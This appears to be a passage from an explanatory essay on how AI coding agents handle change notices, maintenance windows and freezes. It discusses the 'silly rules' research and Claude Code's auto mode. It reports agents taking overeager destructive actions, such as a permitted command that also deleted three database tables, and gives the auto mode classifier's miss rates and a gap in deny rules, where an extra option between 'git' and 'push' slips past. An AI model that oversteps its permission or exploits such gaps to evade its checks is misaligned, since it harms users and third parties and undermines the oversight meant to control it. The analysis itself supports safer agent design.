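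If she waived the notice before the agent found the books_ro account, she was deciding about a table she thought nobody else used, so the agent should tell her what it found and ask again. If she repeats the instruction and the harm is modest and recoverable, the agent can usually go ahead. It can still keep a copy, since she hasn't ruled that out. It should refuse if the deletion would do serious and lasting harm to other people, for instance by destroying the only record of what customers had paid for.

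When a rule has no known author, the agent should try to find out who wrote it. Suppose a settings file contains the unsigned line "never restart on a Friday". The file's history may show who added the line, and the agent can ask that person. If the author has left, whoever now runs the system can retire the rule. Until then, the agent should follow it if that causes little trouble, which is usually true of delaying a restart until Monday. Being unable to think of a reason for the rule is poor evidence that there isn't one, because the line may protect a payroll job that runs on Friday nights. If waiting is risky, say because the restart would install an urgent security fix, the agent should explain the risks of both waiting and restarting to the user. When somebody retires the rule, the agent should record who decided this and why, so that nobody has to repeat the search.

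### An argument for keeping pointless rules

Even a rule that protects nobody can be worth following, because people learn from seeing whether others follow it. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule "important" if one person's compliance directly benefits somebody else, and "silly" if it doesn't. Their example is the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men use dark feathers on their arrows and keep the arrows warm in smoke, although neither practice seems to make an arrow work better. The others mock the one man who uses bright feathers, and he doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

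The argument rests on a simulation of groups of 100 members. Some members always punish rule-breaking when they are bystanders and the others never do. When an important rule is at stake, the possible victim gains one point if the bystander is a punisher and loses one if not, so belonging to the group is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. Members don't know the true share, so they estimate it from the bystanders they meet, and they leave if the group no longer seems worthwhile. When a silly rule is at stake, nobody gains or loses from the rule itself, but everyone still sees whether the bystander is a punisher. Punishers give up a small part of their score each time to show that they are willing to punish.

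In one test, 60% of the members really were punishers, but the researchers had shaken everyone's confidence. A member's estimate of the share was:

(1.2 + punishers seen) ÷ (2 + bystanders seen)

The estimate starts at 60%. A single meeting with a non-punisher lowers it to 1.2 ÷ 3 = 40%, which could make an unlucky member leave a good group. In a settled group with starting numbers of 30 and 50, the same meeting lowers it only to 59%. Silly rules help a shaken group because members see more bystanders before much is at stake. When nine in ten interactions involved silly rules and the fee was low, about 75% of groups survived to the end of the period shown, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members, even when they survived.

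The researchers then cut the true share of punishers to 40%, so leaving was the right decision. Groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) finds that silly rules also help simulated agents learn, by trial and error, to enforce rules and comply with them.

A software team could benefit in a similar way if its agent recorded every change in a shared log, including changes that affect nobody. If the agent writes only when it thinks somebody is affected, a week without entries could mean that it had nothing to report or that it had stopped reporting. An agent that considers only the current change would easily overlook this benefit.

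This benefit depends on the rules imposing little burden, though. In settled groups, members already had a good idea of how many others punished rule-breakers, so silly rules were only a burden. With a fee of 0.02 points per interaction, the settled groups with the most silly rules collapsed quickly. Trivial notices similarly use up readers' attention, so the argument supports a log that people can consult when they want to, but gives little support for mass emails. It gives no support for notices in a one-person shop where nobody looks at the log. Applying findings about punishing rule-breakers to posting notices is also only an analogy.

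Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that when following every rule would have major downsides, an AI system should put the important ones first. An agent making an urgent repair can therefore ignore the team's preferred format for log entries, but it should still warn the people whose service is about to restart. They leave open what happens when many AI systems join a human group and ignore its silly rules, as self-driving cars might on a motorway. People would then have fewer chances to see whether anyone still enforces the rules. Robots that enforce arbitrary rules could also be a problem, since they might change what the rules mean to people.

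### Keeping the norms without an organisation

A lone user has no announcements channel or change board, but an agent can usually find a substitute:

| Practice | What the agent can use | Whom it helps | Whom it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The message saved with a change to code | Anyone who later investigates a fault | People who never open the code |
| Notice | A tag or comment on the table, server or folder | Anyone who looks at the resource itself | Scripts, and people who see the data through another program |
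| Notice | A message that the user passes on | People whom only the user can name | People the user has forgotten |
| Window | A quiet hour found in the access log | Everyone who uses the system at busier times | Rare users who happen to need that hour |
| Freeze | A calendar, a deployment setting or an instruction file | Everyone who relies on the system during the freeze | People affected by a freeze that nobody wrote down |

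A notice to the accountant could read: "On 4 May I will delete the table old_sales, which the account books_ro can read. Please tell me before then if you use it. I will keep a copy until June next year." The notice includes the account name because the accountant may recognise it more readily than the table name.

The user is often the best person to send a change notice. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed engineers who hand most of their work to Claude Code but don't let it write to other people unchecked. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. Kai Zhou of Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but switches it off when the agent reviews a colleague's work, so that he can check what goes out. An agent can respect this preference by drafting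 the notice and leaving the user to send it. Before making the change, the agent should confirm that the user sent the notice, since nobody has been warned until then.

To choose a window, the agent can count requests by the hour over at least a month, so that the count includes a month-end. It should leave out its own requests and convert the times to local time, since many logs use UTC. Then it can pick the quietest hour when somebody is available to make repairs, and check who still uses the system during that hour. If the shop receives only a dozen requests between eight and nine in the morning, but one of them is a supplier's daily stock update, nine o'clock may be a better choice.

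An agent should check for a freeze before it starts a task and again before the change goes live, because a freeze can begin during a long task. If it finds that somebody has switched off automatic deployments, it should treat that as a possible freeze and ask before switching them back on.

A Claude Code user can record a freeze in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions. Anthropic's *Auto mode config* explains that the agent and the model that checks it both read this file. A freeze stated only in the conversation is less safe, because the software shortens long conversations and may drop the message. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, a setting that blocks matching commands whatever the user or the models later decide. These rules match commands as written, so a rule against commands beginning "git push" can miss a push that has an extra option between the two words.

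### Auto mode as a working default

Auto mode is a useful example because it has to apply rules about other people's work thousands of times a day. The agent can read files and edit code inside the project without a check, since people can review those edits later. Most other actions go to the second model, the classifier. At first, the classifier treated only the user's current code repository as trusted. It now also treats the rest of the working folder and the remote copies that were connected when the session began as trusted, and everything else as external until the user lists it.

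The classifier can't determine who depends on a resource, so its rules use clues such as who created it and how much a command would affect. The agent may delete the exact jobs it started earlier in the session. It isn't allowed to run a command on a shared cluster that would affect other users' jobs, or to delete files from a shared temporary folder by pattern or age instead of by name.

In the March 2026 tests, a quick first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of the 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 overeager ones. A slower second check then reviewed the blocked actions, which cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted missing about five more overeager actions to avoid about 800 needless interruptions. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could easily be noticeably higher or lower than 17%.

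In most of the misses, the classifier didn't check for what Anthropic calls "consent for the blast radius of the action". For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as approval for a command that overwrites the project's history. Engineers reworded the instructions to fix this, but each change did more harm than good. An outside test, *Shall We Approve?* (2026), describes auto mode allowing a command that the user had requested but that also deleted three database tables.

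Auto mode would probably allow the deletion in the invented shop too. A default rule stops the agent from deleting a table it didn't create unless the user names the table, and the owner has named it. Users can override most default blocks by describing the exact action. The built-in exception is the block on sending private data outside, which no request can unlock. Naming the table shows that the owner knows what she is deleting, but not that she knows who reads it. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. This suits long unattended tasks, but it discourages the one question that would have revealed that the accountant reads the table.

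Asking for approval at every step is no better. In March, users were accepting 93% of permission prompts, and in August Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. It also described an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Only six testers stopped a command that auto mode would have allowed, so using both checks would still have let 110 commands through.

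The testers weren't working on their own projects, and someone whose database was at risk might have read more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, unlike deleting an old table. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

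Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. None of these figures separates harm to the user from harm to other people. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

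In the August data, users rejected only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work. An agent that wants its user to think about the accountant should therefore raise the matter in the plan, because the user will probably approve a later prompt for the deletion without much thought.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that agents should fill in missing details while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the 29 October version of the Model Spec made controlling and communicating side effects a user-level principle and gave clearer guidance on authorisation. The principle had previously been root-level, the highest level. thezvi explains that users can explicitly override a user-level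 principle and regrets the change, but accepts that it may make little practical difference.

The demotion seems reasonable for side effects on the user's own files, but side effects often fall on someone who isn't in the conversation and can't object. Other parts of the Spec may still protect that person. One of its five values is to minimise harm, and the October version added guidance on following relevant social norms, which could plausibly include a team's change calendar.

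Two of the new provisions limit when an agent may set a norm aside. The first says the model shouldn't get round a restriction by delegating, so an agent under a freeze can't hand the change to another agent. The second, which stayed at root level, says the model should treat side effects as real unless somebody explicitly tells it otherwise, even when the task looks like a test. An agent that followed it wouldn't skip a notice just because a database looked like a practice copy.

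OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In OpenAI's own tests of compliance with the Spec, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Those scores cover the whole Spec, so they don't show how well the models control side effects.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes the company's constitution for its Claude models, which warns that rules can "lead to poor outcomes when followed rigidly" and that judgement can adapt to new situations. thezvi draws a similar contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and the constitution's emphasis on character. An agent needs judgement to decide whether anyone would use a change notice, or lose service if the work were done outside a maintenance window, because no list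 could cover every table and every reader. A fixed rule is safer for freezes, because the agent may never have been told the reason for the freeze. Anthropic has in effect used such a rule in auto mode, where the model can't decide for itself that a user's "wait" has expired.
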